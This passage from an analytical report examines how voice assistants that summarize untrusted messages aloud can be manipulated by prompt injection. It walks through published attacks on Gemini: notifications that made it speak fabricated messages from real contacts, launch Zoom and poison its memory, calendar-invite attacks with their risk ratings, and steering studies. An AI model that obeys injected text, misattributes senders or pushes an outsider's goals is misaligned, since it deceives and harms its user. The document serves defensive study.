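# Voice assistants that summarize untrusted text aloud: security and alignment risks

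## How a spoken summary is made and what it leaves out

A voice assistant, such as Apple's Siri, Google's Gemini or Amazon's Alexa, is software that takes requests and gives answers by speech, on a phone, speaker, car, headset or pair of glasses. Early assistants mostly set timers, played music and read out short messages word for word. Newer ones rely on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. These models let an assistant condense a message or answer a question about it. A driver who asks for new messages may hear a one-sentence version of a long text, and someone who asks when a band is coming to town may hear an answer that the model assembled from several web pages.

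Much of the text that assistants summarize aloud is untrusted, meaning that someone other than the user or the assistant's maker could have written it. Anyone who has a user's phone number can send them a message, and anyone can publish a web page. A person reading a message on a screen sees the sender, the time and the actual words. A listener hears a summary in the same synthetic voice that gives the weather, and has to trust it or check the original. The summary can be wrong because the model made a mistake, or because someone wrote the source text to change the spoken answer.

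### From message to voice

An assistant can speak someone else's text in two ways. In verbatim reading, a synthetic voice reads the source text word for word. In a spoken summary, a language model first rewords the source text, and the voice reads the new version. Answering a question about a message also counts as a spoken summary here. If a user asks which day a parcel is coming and the assistant answers "Thursday", the model has picked one detail out of a message and put it in its own words.

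An invented example illustrates the stages. At 2:10 on a Tuesday afternoon, a text message arrives from a number the phone's owner has never saved. It reads: "Larkfield Couriers: We tried to deliver parcel 4471 today but nobody was in. We will try again on THURSDAY between 9 am and 1 pm. If you want a different day, choose one before 6 pm on Wednesday using the link below. Please have ID ready if the parcel needs a signature." A link to the firm's rebooking page follows on its own line. The message is legitimate, and nobody tampers with anything.

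The messaging app stores the message's original wording, the sending number and the time of arrival. These details, along with the name of the app, are the message's provenance, the record of where a piece of text came from. The record lists the sender only as a number. The firm's name appears in the body of the message because whoever wrote the message typed it there.

Next the assistant fetches the text, either when the notification comes in or when the owner asks. A question such as "when is my parcel coming?" requires a search. In iOS 27, the iPhone software that Apple released in September 2026, a coordinating program can consult an index of data from apps such as Mail, Calendar and Messages, according to the Apple news site MacRumors. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern as a loop in which the model calls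 a tool, the tool runs, and the result goes back into the model's working memory, sometimes several times before the model answers. Developers decide how much information about the text's source the tool returns with it. If the tool returns only the body of a message, the model has no sender's number to pass on.

The model then rewrites the message. Suppose the owner asks for new messages on Wednesday morning and the model produces: "Larkfield Couriers missed you today and will come back on Thursday morning. You can change the day if you need to." This summary contains two errors, although most people would be content with it. The missed delivery was yesterday, but the model copied "today" from a message written on Tuesday. The summary also says the courier will return in the morning, when the delivery window runs until an hour past noon. It omits the Wednesday deadline, the parcel number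 and the request for ID.

The summary also changes the spoken attribution, the part of a spoken answer that identifies who wrote or published something, and this change is harder to hear. The original message came from an unknown number and opened with a firm's name, but the summary presents the firm as the established source. That attribution is based entirely on the name given in the message.

Text-to-speech software turns the written summary into sound. Capitals and line breaks have no obvious spoken form, and quotation marks usually go unspoken, so a listener may not be able to tell where the assistant's words stop and the sender's begin. A screen can mark the difference. 9to5Google reports that when Android phones summarize notifications on screen, the summary starts with a sparkle icon and appears in italics, and expanding the notification shows the full thread.

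Finally, the listener may reply. Apple's *Announce Notifications with Siri on AirPods or Beats* explains that Siri waits for a spoken reply after reading a notification, reads the reply back and asks whether to send it. If the listener says "tell them Friday is better", the phone sends those words to the number the message came from, which the listener has never heard.

The table follows the details of the Larkfield message through these stages. It assumes that the app hands the model everything it has.

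| Detail | On the phone | In the model's input | In the written summary | In the spoken summary | In a verbatim reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's number | Present | Present | Absent; the firm's name takes its place | Absent | Present if the assistant announces the sender |
| App | Present | Present | Absent | Absent | Present if the assistant announces it |
| Time of arrival | Present | Present | Absent; "today" is out of date | Absent | Depends on the assistant |
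| Exact wording | Present | Present | Absent | Absent | Present |
| Link address | Present | Present | Absent | Absent | Depends on the assistant |
| Formatting | Present | Capitals and line break present | Absent | Absent | Mostly absent |

Reading the message verbatim keeps far more of it but takes longer. At 150 words a minute, the original message lasts about 21 seconds and the summary about eight. Verbatim reading also doesn't establish who sent the message, since the voice would still open with "Larkfield Couriers" no matter who typed it.

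### Models that produce speech directly

The stages above are those of a text-first system, in which one program writes the answer and another reads it aloud. Some assistants instead use a single model that produces speech directly. The model predicts a series of codes, each representing a short stretch of sound, and a decoder converts the codes into audio. OpenAI brought this design to ChatGPT's voice mode in 2024 with GPT-4o.

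A direct model would still receive the delivery message as text, so fetching works much as before. A text-first system writes a finished sentence before it makes any sound, and a developer can store that sentence or have software compare it with the original message. A direct model can produce speech without first writing a finished sentence. The developer can have it generate a transcript alongside the audio, or run speech recognition on the output, but then has to make sure that the transcript matches what the listener heard. A direct model also generates tone, pace and emphasis together with the words, and these can make a doubtful statement sound certain.

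Listeners cannot tell which design an assistant uses from how expressive its voice is. Apple (2026), for example, lets users adjust how expressive Siri sounds, which text-to-speech software can do.

### Why a message can act as an instruction

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in numerical form. For the delivery message, that sequence contains the developer's standing instructions, the owner's request and the message itself. Call them *s*, *u* and *d*. The model produces its answer *y* one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on everything before it:

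P(y | s, u, d) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | s, u, d, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

In this formula, *d*, *s* and *u* are all context, with the same standing. Developers place markers between the parts and train models to give priority to the developer and the user, which helps. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and training makes the model tend to follow that priority without guaranteeing it. Security would require a barrier between commands and data. Ordinary database software can offer one, because a programmer can send the command through one channel and the customer's data through another, and the database does not run the data as a command.

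Wang and colleagues trace the weakness to a lack of separation between trusted and untrusted text. They class the developer's and user's prompts as trusted and the results that tools return as untrusted, but both sit in the same working memory. The model processes everything there as one continuous text, so it can treat untrusted material as a trusted instruction.

Indirect prompt injection is text placed in material a model will read so that the model treats it as an instruction. It is called "indirect" because the writer doesn't send the text to the assistant, which instead encounters it when fetching an email, web page or message for the user. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to a 2023 paper by Kai Greshake and colleagues, and describes such instructions as influencing an assistant "beyond the authority granted to that content".

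Legitimate messages often contain instructions, so deleting every instruction from incoming text would not solve the problem. The Larkfield message contains two, one about choosing a day and one about having ID ready. A good summary reports both to the owner, who can decide what to do. The model must therefore base the content of its answer on the message without letting the message change its task, even though the same ordinary sentences can affect both.

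An injected instruction can also affect an answer without making it sound odd. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, the outside party controlled only the content attached to its own product or service and knew nothing about the user. The assistant, running on GPT-5, used information it was allowed to use to give personal reasons for choosing that product. Across three test environments, simulated users approved the product 34 to 77 percentage points more often on average than they did with neutral content. The users were language models and the study did not test listening, so the figures do not measure how often a spoken answer would sway people. The results do show that a redirected assistant can still give relevant and factually grounded advice.

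### What assistants read out in late 2026

Google's help page *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities* says that Gemini shortens lengthy messages and conversations to save time, and that users can always ask to hear messages in full. The feature works on notifications from messaging and social media apps, but not on voice, image or video messages, and Google is releasing it gradually. Shortening by default matters because a listener needs some reason to suspect that a detail is missing before asking for the full text. On headphones, Gemini reads notifications aloud on request, or automatically if the user turns that setting on, according to Google's *Use Gemini on your headphones*.

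In cars with the older Google Assistant, by contrast, the software asks permission to summarize the first time a message of more than 40 words arrives, according to Google's help page for Android Auto and cars with Google built in. If the driver says no, the car plays the full message and turns summaries off. If the driver agrees, it summarizes a single long message, or several messages from one sender or group, and reads other messages without summarizing them. Google warns drivers that the summaries may contain mistakes. The Larkfield message, at 52 words, would be long enough to trigger the request. Group chats are harder to summarize because one summary may cover several people's messages, and the model has to track who said what.

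Apple's documentation is less specific. According to the iOS 26 edition of Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, Siri can announce notifications on the phone's speaker, on headphones, on compatible hearing devices and through CarPlay (Apple's system for using an iPhone from a car's display). On its page about headphone announcements, Apple says Siri reads the notification but doesn't specify whether it reads the exact words. According to an older CarPlay guide from the news site Apple World Today, Siri handles long messages without rewording them. It announces only that a message has come and who sent it, then reads the full text if the driver asks. The iPhone does summarize long or stacked notifications, but the iOS 27 edition of the *iPhone User Guide* presents these summaries as something to scan on the screen and doesn't mention Siri speaking them.

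Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant in iOS 27, does more than read announcements. Apple designed it to answer questions using a user's messages, emails and photos and the web, including through CarPlay and AirPods. On its product page, Apple gives the example of a driver who asks which trailhead a friend suggested and gets the answer at once. Even if that answer is a single name, it is a spoken summary, because the driver hears the model's account of what the friend wrote. Apple announced Siri AI as a beta for recent devices, in English first, and excluded China and, at launch, iPhones and iPads in the European Union.

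Other products speak answers of the same kind. Gemini Live, Google's conversational voice mode, can read a user's Daily Brief aloud on request, according to Android Authority's *Google could soon make it easier to listen to your Gemini Daily* (2026). ChatGPT's voice mode can search the web and speak what it finds. In 2025, Amazon introduced Alexa+, a language-model version of Alexa that can answer questions about emails and documents users share with it. Meta's smart glasses can read incoming messages through speakers in the frame, and they also give access to Meta AI, which composes its own answers.

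Web answers can leave out the important part even when nobody has tampered with them. Tom's Guide's *I just tried Siri AI in the iOS 27 CarPlay beta* describes a reviewer asking Siri, on the way to work, for news or social media posts about heavy traffic on the New Jersey Turnpike. Siri listed construction and road closures. The reviewer doubted this explanation but had to wait until after the drive to check it, and then learned that four trucks had crashed that morning and one person had died. This is one anecdote about test software.

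Christoffel (2026) reported in *CarPlay just got better, here's everything new in iOS 27* that Siri conversations in CarPlay sync automatically to the Siri app on the iPhone, where the user can browse them. A driver who has parked can look up what Siri said, but would still need to go back to the original message or web page to check whether it was right.

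## How listening changes the threat model

The Larkfield message was genuine, and the mistakes in its summary were accidental. Security analysis starts from the case where the message's author wants the listener to hear something false. A threat model for that case describes who the attacker is, what they can access, what they want and what obstacles they face.

### The attacker

Anyone who can get text to the assistant's model is a possible attacker, from a stranger with the user's phone number to a member of the user's group chat. The Hacker News (2026) reported that, with Gemini on Android, anything able to push a notification to the phone could carry an attack. The researcher who found the weakness, Or Yair of the security firm SafeBreach, called the range of entry points "effectively infinite". Google has since patched the flaw, but just as many people can still send a notification.

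These attackers control the words of their own message or page, including any name they type into it. They can't change the developer's instructions, the user's question or the model. They also can't choose when the user will ask for a summary or which other messages the assistant will include, and someone who texts a stranger doesn't hear the summary read aloud. Security researchers nevertheless tend to assume a capable attacker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual assumptions that the attacker knows the system's design, including its defenses, and can keep revising the text.

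The attacker wants the listener to believe or do something, such as wait at home on the wrong day, call a number, pay a bill or pick one product over another. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that reports a $500 invoice as $50. The amount is the only error, and the assistant does nothing beyond giving the summary the user asked for.

An attacker who controls part of the source text can change what the assistant says without malicious software on the phone, a stolen account or a cloned voice. A cloned voice helps a caller who has to sound like the listener's mother. In *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams*, Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit (2026) want phones to detect that kind of call. An altered spoken response, however, comes in the assistant's usual voice. According to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack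 Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*, SafeBreach produced such responses with Gemini and made them appear to come from trusted contacts, but found no sign that anyone had used the method on real victims.

An attacker may not need an injected instruction. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The risk lies in the claim of approval, which may be true. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) likewise points out that defenses that separate instructions from data do not protect web-reading research assistants from false content that contains no instructions.

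Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested whether software could detect such claims. They wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails. Each pair differed in one clause, which in one version claimed an authority the user had never granted. Two detectors ranked a random email with the false claim above a random one without it 43% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What changes for a listener

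Chang and colleagues classify an injection as hidden when the view available to the person checking it, including any assistive technology, omits or conceals the text. Someone who hears only a spoken summary has no view of the source, so by this definition every injection is hidden from them, even one in plain sentences that anybody would find odd on a screen. The attacker therefore doesn't need to take extra steps to conceal the text, as they would if the target were reading it.

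The model that read the attacker's words may also state who sent them. On a screen, the messaging app can show the sender's name or number from its own record, separately from the model's text. Speech has no such separate space. Even if fixed software announces the sender and the model supplies the rest, both parts come out in the same voice, so the listener can't tell where one ends and the other begins. Models are also bad at identifying where text came from. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that they infer who is speaking more from a text's style than from its label.

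Narisetty and colleagues mention a parallel with older telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as the conversation. Callers could forge the tones, so the industry moved the control signals to a separate channel. A spoken summary similarly carries the sender's name and claims over one channel. If the listener asks who sent a message, the answer may come from the model that the message has already misled, unless the developer has ordinary software look up the record.

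What the listener heard may also differ from what the system recorded. According to OpenAI's reference pages for voice developers, the server produces audio faster than it plays. When a user interrupts, the application has to send a command that cuts the unplayed audio and deletes the stored transcript, so that the transcript won't contain words the user never heard. One developer complained on OpenAI's forum, in *RealTime API interruptions don't properly trim the transcript*, that the command did not work as described. Another, in *Interrupt realtime audio with text message*, found that the text on screen kept running after the voice had stopped.

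The record of what the user said can also be inaccurate. A separate speech recognition model writes it, and OpenAI warns that this transcript may diverge from what the voice model understood. The forum posts are individual complaints about one developer interface, and consumer assistants may handle interruptions better. But if a driver interrupts a summary before the assistant reaches its closing warning, "I don't recognize the number," a log that includes the warning would mislead anyone who later tried to work out why the driver believed the message.

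A listener also has to ask for a repeat to hear a sentence again, whereas a reader can look back without deciding to. An assistant that reads text verbatim will repeat the same words, but one that summarizes may word its summary differently the second time. Agreement between the two summaries is weak evidence that either is right, because the same model produced both from the same text.

People often use a voice assistant because their hands and eyes are busy. A driver who hears something doubtful has only one good way to check it, and looking at the phone while driving is dangerous. Checking while cooking or walking the dog is less dangerous but still inconvenient. The attacker doesn't create these conditions and can't count on them, but benefits when they occur.

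When an assistant keeps the microphone open for a reply, as Siri does, the listener can answer within seconds, before they have time to doubt what they heard. Reading the reply back confirms its wording but doesn't verify who will receive it.

An immediate answer also affects defenses that rely on the user's approval, because they treat what the user says directly as trustworthy. If the assistant misdescribes a request and the listener says "yes", the assistant receives a genuine instruction from its own user. Narisetty and colleagues warn that asking people to approve actions lets attackers target human judgment and wears people out with requests. A person approving by voice may know nothing about the matter except what the assistant has just told them.

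The table compares the three ways of presenting a message. It assumes the reader of the written summary is holding the phone and the listener is not looking at one.

| Point of comparison | Written summary | Verbatim reading | Spoken summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the source | Usually a tap away | The listener hears the words but no link or layout | None, unless the listener asks for the full text or picks up the phone |
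| Who states the sender | The app can show its own label beside the model's text | Software can announce the sender; the message may still open with a false name | The model or the software, in a single voice |
| Match between output and record | Close, since the system can store the text it shows | Close, since the source text is the script | Close if the system writes text first; less certain if a model produces speech directly |
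| Checking again | Reread at any pace | Ask for a repeat and hear the same words | Ask for a repeat and perhaps hear new wording |
| Demands on a busy person | Can wait until the person looks | Takes longest, and continues whether or not the person is attending | Short, with little sign of what is missing |
| Speed of reply | The person types or taps | Can be immediate | Can be immediate, and rests on the model's version |

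Verbatim reading does better than the spoken summary in several rows, but it doesn't protect against a plain lie, because it reads the lie out in full. The written summary also has weaknesses, since a reader who never opens the message gets no more of the source than someone who hears the spoken summary.

### Whom the assistant serves

The threat model so far treats the assistant as a machine that someone can misuse. There is also the alignment question of whether the assistant does what its user would want when it processes a third party's text.

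Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, defines a "principal" as someone whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. The principals are Anthropic, businesses that build products on Claude, and users. Emails, documents and search results are not principals. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, the model should not obey them directly, but should take their presence into account when deciding how to act for its principals. OpenAI has a comparable scheme, the Chain of Command, for settling conflicts among instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

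Larkfield is a third party under either scheme, so the assistant should report its request for ID without pressing the user to comply.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* showed in product tests that an assistant can serve the sender without making a false statement. Wang and colleagues extended those tests to 25 conversations of up to five exchanges, in which an outside party wanted the user to join an event, take on unpaid work or make a similar commitment. GPT-5 played both the assistant and the user. With the outsider's steering text present, the assistant gave material support to the outsider's goal in 92% of conversations, up from 32% without it. When the simulated user resisted, the assistant's next reply still backed the goal 31% of the time, up from 21%. Full approval rose from two conversations to six (8% to 24%). The sample was small and no human took part, but the pattern matters for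 voice because spoken assistants also hold conversations with several exchanges. An assistant that has started supporting an outsider's goal can argue for it repeatedly, and the listener has no text to reread.

An assistant can also fail its user by not mentioning suspicious text. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian placed 4,300 injections written for a public contest inside ordinary emails, then asked two models to summarize the emails and flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent the emails the attackers wanted. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 90% of the injections, but SecAlign-70B, a version of it trained further to resist injection, flagged only 55%. Both models were perfectly secure by the usual measure, which counts harmful actions, yet the second would not have told its user about nearly half the attempts. Someone reading the inbox might notice the strange email anyway, but a listener depends on the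 assistant to mention it.

The most common failure is probably that the assistant repeats a stranger's claim as its own. Suppose the user gets a text about a parcel, signed Larkfield Couriers, from a number they haven't saved. If the assistant says "Your parcel is coming on Thursday" instead of "A text from a number you haven't saved, signed Larkfield Couriers, says your parcel is coming on Thursday", the user will judge the claim by how often the assistant is right, when they should judge it by how often texts from unknown numbers are true.

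Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue, informally, that no fixed rule can solve this problem. An attacker can always make a false claim about who sent or approved a request, one that would make the request proper if it were true. The model has no outside evidence to distinguish false claims from true ones, so rejecting them all would block legitimate requests, and accepting them would let attacks through.

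That argument is convincing for an assistant that has to act, by paying the refund or not. An assistant that only reports can pass on the claim with its source and leave open whether it is true. Often the phone already has relevant evidence, the number the message came from. Including it makes the answer longer, and a listener who doesn't recognize the number may still not know whether the claim is true, though they would at least know that it came from a stranger.

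### Telling an attack from an honest mistake

The model copied "today" from a day-old message without anyone trying to make it do so. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* is a commentary on the document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave. It interprets the document's category of "execution errors" narrowly, as mistakes a model makes while doing a task it understands. The outdated "today" fits that definition. The April edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) recommends limiting the damage from errors by expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. These measures would also help against attacks. In August 2026 OpenAI added clearer guidance on handling false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

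A single wrong answer doesn't reveal which kind of error it is. In principle one can test for outside influence by removing the suspect passage and running the model again. In the notation used earlier, let *d′* be the source text *d* without the passage, and *F* the set of answers that contain the false statement. The influence of the passage is then

Δ = P(F | s, u, d) − P(F | s, u, d′)

A large positive Δ shows that the passage causes the false answer. It doesn't show that anyone intended this, since an honest but clumsily written message could have the same effect. If the false answer appears just as often without the passage, the model is making the mistake by itself.

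Accuracy on everyday messages is a poor guide to security. An assistant that misreports one message in a thousand would be reliable if its errors fell at random, but an attacker looks for a message the assistant will misreport and sends that one.

The unsupported attribution in the Larkfield summary was an honest mistake, but an impostor could get the same result just by typing a firm's name. Better attribution would fix both problems, which matters more than whether the result is called an attack or an error.

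### The "nothing new" objection

A skeptic could make a good case that these risks are ordinary prompt injection with spoken output. Narisetty and colleagues trace the missing barrier between commands and data through decades of older flaws, and note that in databases and web browsers, building the barrier worked better than trying to recognize malicious input. Adding speech doesn't change that barrier. If developers could secure the text, the speech made from it would be secure too, and if they can't, reading it aloud makes little difference.

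The skeptic can also point to a test by Narisetty and colleagues in which a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, handled calendar and email tasks with instructions injected into the material. None of the attacks succeeded, even without a defense. In the run described in the paper, the user asked for a summary of the day's appointments, and the model gave it and ignored the injected instruction. Perhaps reading and summarizing are less risky than acting.

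The objection is right about the cause but weaker on the consequences. That test counted an attack as successful only if the model carried out the attacker's action, such as sending an email, so it provides little evidence about attempts to change the summary itself. Chang and colleagues took 40 tasks from the same benchmark and rewrote the attacks to stay on the user's topic, depend on a condition and change only the content of what the assistant did or reported. GPT-5.6 Luna had resisted all the original attacks, but 17.5% of the rewritten ones succeeded against it. The rewrites changed all three properties together, so it is unknown how much the focus on content contributed.

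The most promising defenses put a separate program between the model and its tools to block forbidden actions. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that this does not stop a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary. The remaining safeguard is a person who can check the source, which is possible with a written answer but often isn't when someone makes a decision while listening to a spoken summary.

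Chang and colleagues reasonably argue that a difference deserves its own place in a threat model if it changes what a defense has to observe, where it can intervene or what it assumes. The missing source qualifies because a defense that relies on users to inspect the original fails for a driver, however well it works at a desk. The shared voice for sender and content also qualifies, since a trustworthy label needs some signal that the model's wording can't imitate. Both are differences of kind, but they come from the situation rather than from sound itself. A blind person using a screen reader, which speaks the text on the screen or shows it in braille, may be able to move to the original message and hear it word for word, and a sighted person holding the phone can read it.

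Listening differs in kind from reading only when the assistant generates speech directly, because a check on the transcript may then miss what the listener heard. The other differences are of degree, since readers are also busy, forget what they read and tap "reply" too fast. Speech plausibly makes each of these problems worse, and several together could matter a good deal, but that is a guess until someone measures it.

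An experiment could settle much of the argument by giving people the same false answer in three forms: a written summary with the original a tap away, a written summary alone, and a spoken summary. If people hardly ever open the original, readers gain little in practice from having it, and the skeptic is right on the main point. If people do worse only when the original is unavailable, access to the source is what matters, and developers should worry less about the voice. If they do even worse with the spoken summary than with the written summary alone, listening adds a risk of its own. Security testers could make a similar comparison by running identical attacks against the same assistant in text and in speech, and scoring both what it tells the user and what it does.

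## Security tests of assistants and email summarizers

Published security tests cover parts of this comparison. Researchers have made an assistant speak false messages, and others have made email summarizers write false summaries. The email results matter for voice because a text-first assistant would read the same false summaries aloud.

Many of these tests come from companies that sell security products, including SafeBreach, Forcepoint and Permiso. They know the field, but they also gain customers when a threat looks serious. Journalists have covered most of the tests, usually by reporting the security company's findings and sometimes asking the product's maker for comment. Their articles are useful for dates and the maker's response, but describing a test doesn't confirm its result. The maker's confirmation that it reproduced or fixed the flaw is stronger evidence.

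### False messages in Gemini's voice

SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (June 3, 2026) contains the most direct test of a spoken answer. It details the Gemini flaw that Or Yair found, in which a crafted notification could change what the assistant said aloud.

In one demonstration, Gemini announced a WhatsApp message in which the user's manager asked for research documents to be put in a shared online folder. The manager had sent no such message, but Gemini named the app and the sender and presented the request as the manager's own words.

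Unlike the Larkfield summary, this answer had a full spoken attribution, but the attribution was false. Requiring the assistant to always name the sender would not have helped, because the model supplied the false name.

Yair also had Gemini attribute a false message to a real contact whose name the attacker did not know in advance. A fraudster normally has to find out who the target's manager or sister is before impersonating them. Yair argues that removing this step would let an attacker send the same message to millions of people. The demonstrations show that the false attribution can work, but they don't test it at that scale.

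An attacker could also exploit users' trust in Gemini, for example by having it report an error and tell the user to click something. Yair considers the false messages from contacts more dangerous because people already trust those they know, and might act on a manager's request that they would question if it came from an assistant. SafeBreach therefore advises developers to consider users' trust in other people as well as in the AI system.

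Yair also found that Gemini could take a spoken "yes" as consent to something the user had not heard. In other demonstrations, Gemini opened connected windows, launched a video call on Zoom, and scheduled a daily task to read the user's recent messages. The Zoom demonstration was less realistic than the one with false messages because it used a phone that Yair had set up to contact a local server.

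Gemini also saved a false name for the user in its long-term memory, which the team's earlier calendar attacks had not achieved. That memory is tied to the user's account, and The Hacker News pointed out that the false name would therefore carry over to the user's other devices. A false saved fact could be harder to trace than a false message, because if Gemini used it in a spoken answer weeks later, the user might have no reason to connect the answer with an old notification.

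Yair reported the findings to Google on August 17, 2025. On November 14, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated the reported issues. The classifier screens incoming text for signs of an attack but does not separate commands from data. SafeBreach relays Google's confirmation but does not report a retest of its own.

The flaw affected only Android, because the Gemini feature that reads notifications does not exist on iPhones or the web. Google made the change on its own servers, so users had nothing to install. Users who want to rule out this route can stop Gemini from reading notifications. The Hacker News noted that SafeBreach lists no CVE, an identifier in the public catalog of known software flaws. TechRepublic and The Hacker News both reported no evidence that attackers had used the flaw against real victims.

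SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* gives matching dates and describes the flaw as especially concerning for people who use Gemini hands-free, such as drivers. That concern is reasonable, but it is inferred from how these people use Gemini, not from an experiment. Yair writes that a listener is "highly likely to comply" with a poisoned answer, but this was not tested on listeners.

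SafeBreach also concludes in its post that attackers can carry out notification attacks "reliably", but it does not report how many times Yair tried each one or how often it worked. The only rate it gives is for an older technique, which Gemini refused in every attempt. The recorded demonstrations show that the false messages were possible on a widely used assistant. An attack that worked once in 20 tries would be a different risk from one that worked every time, but it would still matter when sending a notification costs almost nothing.

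### The calendar attacks and their risk ratings

SafeBreach's work followed a larger project by Yair and two university researchers. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) described 14 attack scenarios against Gemini's web app, its mobile app and Google Assistant. The attacker sent the target a calendar invitation or an email, or shared a document. The attack took effect only when the target asked the assistant about meetings, mail or files. The researchers used only their own accounts.

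They sorted the scenarios into five threat classes. Short-term context poisoning changes the assistant's answers within one conversation, while long-term memory poisoning changes what it saves about the user. In tool misuse, the attacker uses the tool that fetched the text for another purpose, such as deleting a calendar event. Automatic agent invocation activates a different part of Gemini, such as its smart home controls. Automatic app invocation opens other apps on the phone, such as a browser or Zoom.

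In one scenario, the user asked Google Assistant about upcoming meetings, and the assistant read out a false medical result followed by abuse. Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes the same demonstration, in which the words also appeared on the screen.

The researchers did not run a new demonstration for every scenario. They relied on earlier work by the security researcher Johann Rehberger for disinformation through Gemini's saved memory. They presented a worm, which would spread from inbox to inbox, as an extension of their attack for stealing email.

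Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats as high, very high or critical, using an adapted standard for assessing cybersecurity risks in cars. They first scored each threat's possible harm to finances, daily operations, safety and privacy. Each score was negligible, minor, moderate, severe or critical, and the worst of the four became the threat's impact. For instance, a financial loss under $100 counts as minor and one over $10,000 as critical.

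For likelihood, they gave six factors a score from 0 to 3, with 3 the most favorable to the attacker, and took the average:

L = (equipment + expertise + opportunity + knowledge + preparation time + user interaction) / 6

Most of the attacks needed only a laptop, a graduate's computer skills, the target's email address and less than a day of preparation. An attacker could try at any time, and the user had only to ask a common question. The average is

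L = (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

A score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". The researchers then used a grid to combine impact and likelihood into a risk rating. For example, a very likely attack with critical impact gets a critical rating.

The 73% figure differs slightly from the paper's text, which lists ten of the 14 threats as high or above, or 71%, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion. The published percentage matches 11 out of 15, and the results table has separate columns for two ways of starting the Zoom call, so the researchers may have counted that scenario twice. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), the abstract of a later conference talk on the same work, gives the number of exploits as 15.

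The lower ratings after mitigation need more care. Nassi and colleagues considered a package of defenses that included limits on how one tool can trigger another, checks on inputs and outputs, and user confirmation. They judged that an attacker would then need expert knowledge of AI, a cluster of specialized processors, detailed knowledge of the defenses and months of preparation. With those scores, the average falls to

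L = (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17

This counts as "unlikely", and the ratings drop to between very low and medium. The researchers estimated the new scores without rerunning the attacks against the defenses.

The estimate is also just below 1.2, the upper limit for "unlikely". Raising any one of the six scores by one point would bring the average to 1.33, or "moderately likely". The last column of the table shows the result the researchers' own grid would give in that case.

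| Threat | Impact | Rating before defenses | Estimated rating after | Rating after, with one factor a point higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening windows, streaming video, stealing email, worm | Critical | Critical | Medium | High |
| Phishing | Critical | Very high | Medium | High |
| Stealing meeting details | Severe | Very high | Medium | High |
| Reading out abuse | Moderate | High | Low | Medium |
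| Spam | Minor | Medium | Very low | Low |
| Disinformation | Negligible | Low | Very low | Very low |

The earlier ratings are more robust. Subtracting a point from the original 2.5 would lower most of the attacks from "very likely" to "likely", but every threat in the table rated high or above would still be rated at least high.

Yair reported the notification attack in August 2025, the same month the team presented the calendar attacks at the Black Hat security conference. Google had already deployed new defenses. Yair describes getting past them by trial and error from outside the system, without the detailed knowledge of the defenses that the lower estimate assumed an attacker would need. This suggests that experts can easily overestimate how much work a new defense will create for an attacker, though it doesn't refute the estimate, because Google's defenses differed from the package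 in the paper.

These ratings help a company decide which problems to fix first. In this system, "very likely" means that an attack is easy to attempt. The six factors don't include how often the attack succeeds, how many people want to try it or how often a victim believes the result. Andy Wen, a security manager at Google, told Wired that real prompt injection attacks were "exceedingly rare" and that nobody had maliciously exploited these flaws. His statement is compatible with the high ratings because an attack that is easy to attempt can still be rare.

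The impact scores also fit spoken summaries poorly. Disinformation ranks lowest of all the threats because the researchers scored its effect on the user's mood and wellbeing. For phishing, they counted what the user might do next, such as giving away a password, and rated the impact critical. They also describe the impact of disinformation as minor in the text but negligible in the table. A minor impact would raise its original rating from low to medium.

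A false spoken message can also lead a listener to act. On the researchers' scale, the harm would be severe if a listener heard that a supplier had changed its bank details and then sent $5,000 to a thief, but minor if a false statement only made the listener briefly uneasy. Both harms begin with the same kind of altered answer, so a developer can learn little about the danger of a particular spoken summary from a single rating for disinformation.

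Google and the researchers disagreed about how realistic the tests were. Wen said the researchers had changed the default settings that control who can add events to a user's calendar. The researchers replied that some of the attacks had also worked through email subjects or document titles, which don't depend on those settings. In their paper, they acknowledge that calendar settings affect whether an invitation reaches the calendar, but argue that most people keep the defaults.

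In its statement in the paper, Google calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers recorded the attacks on Google's products. Google also thanks them for helping it find and stop a new attack. It says it then strengthened user confirmations, link handling and the detection of injected instructions, and reran the original attacks and many variations in its internal tests. It gives no success rates from before or after these changes. Wen told Wired that the research had sped up the rollout of these defenses.

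### Altered email summaries

An injection's effect on an answer is easier to measure in email summarizers, because a tester can save each summary and compare it with the email. The most carefully counted result is in Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, which the security company Forcepoint published in August 2026. Gibney built a simple summarizer that ran inside Microsoft Outlook and sent each email to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. The model's standing instructions were only to summarize the email.

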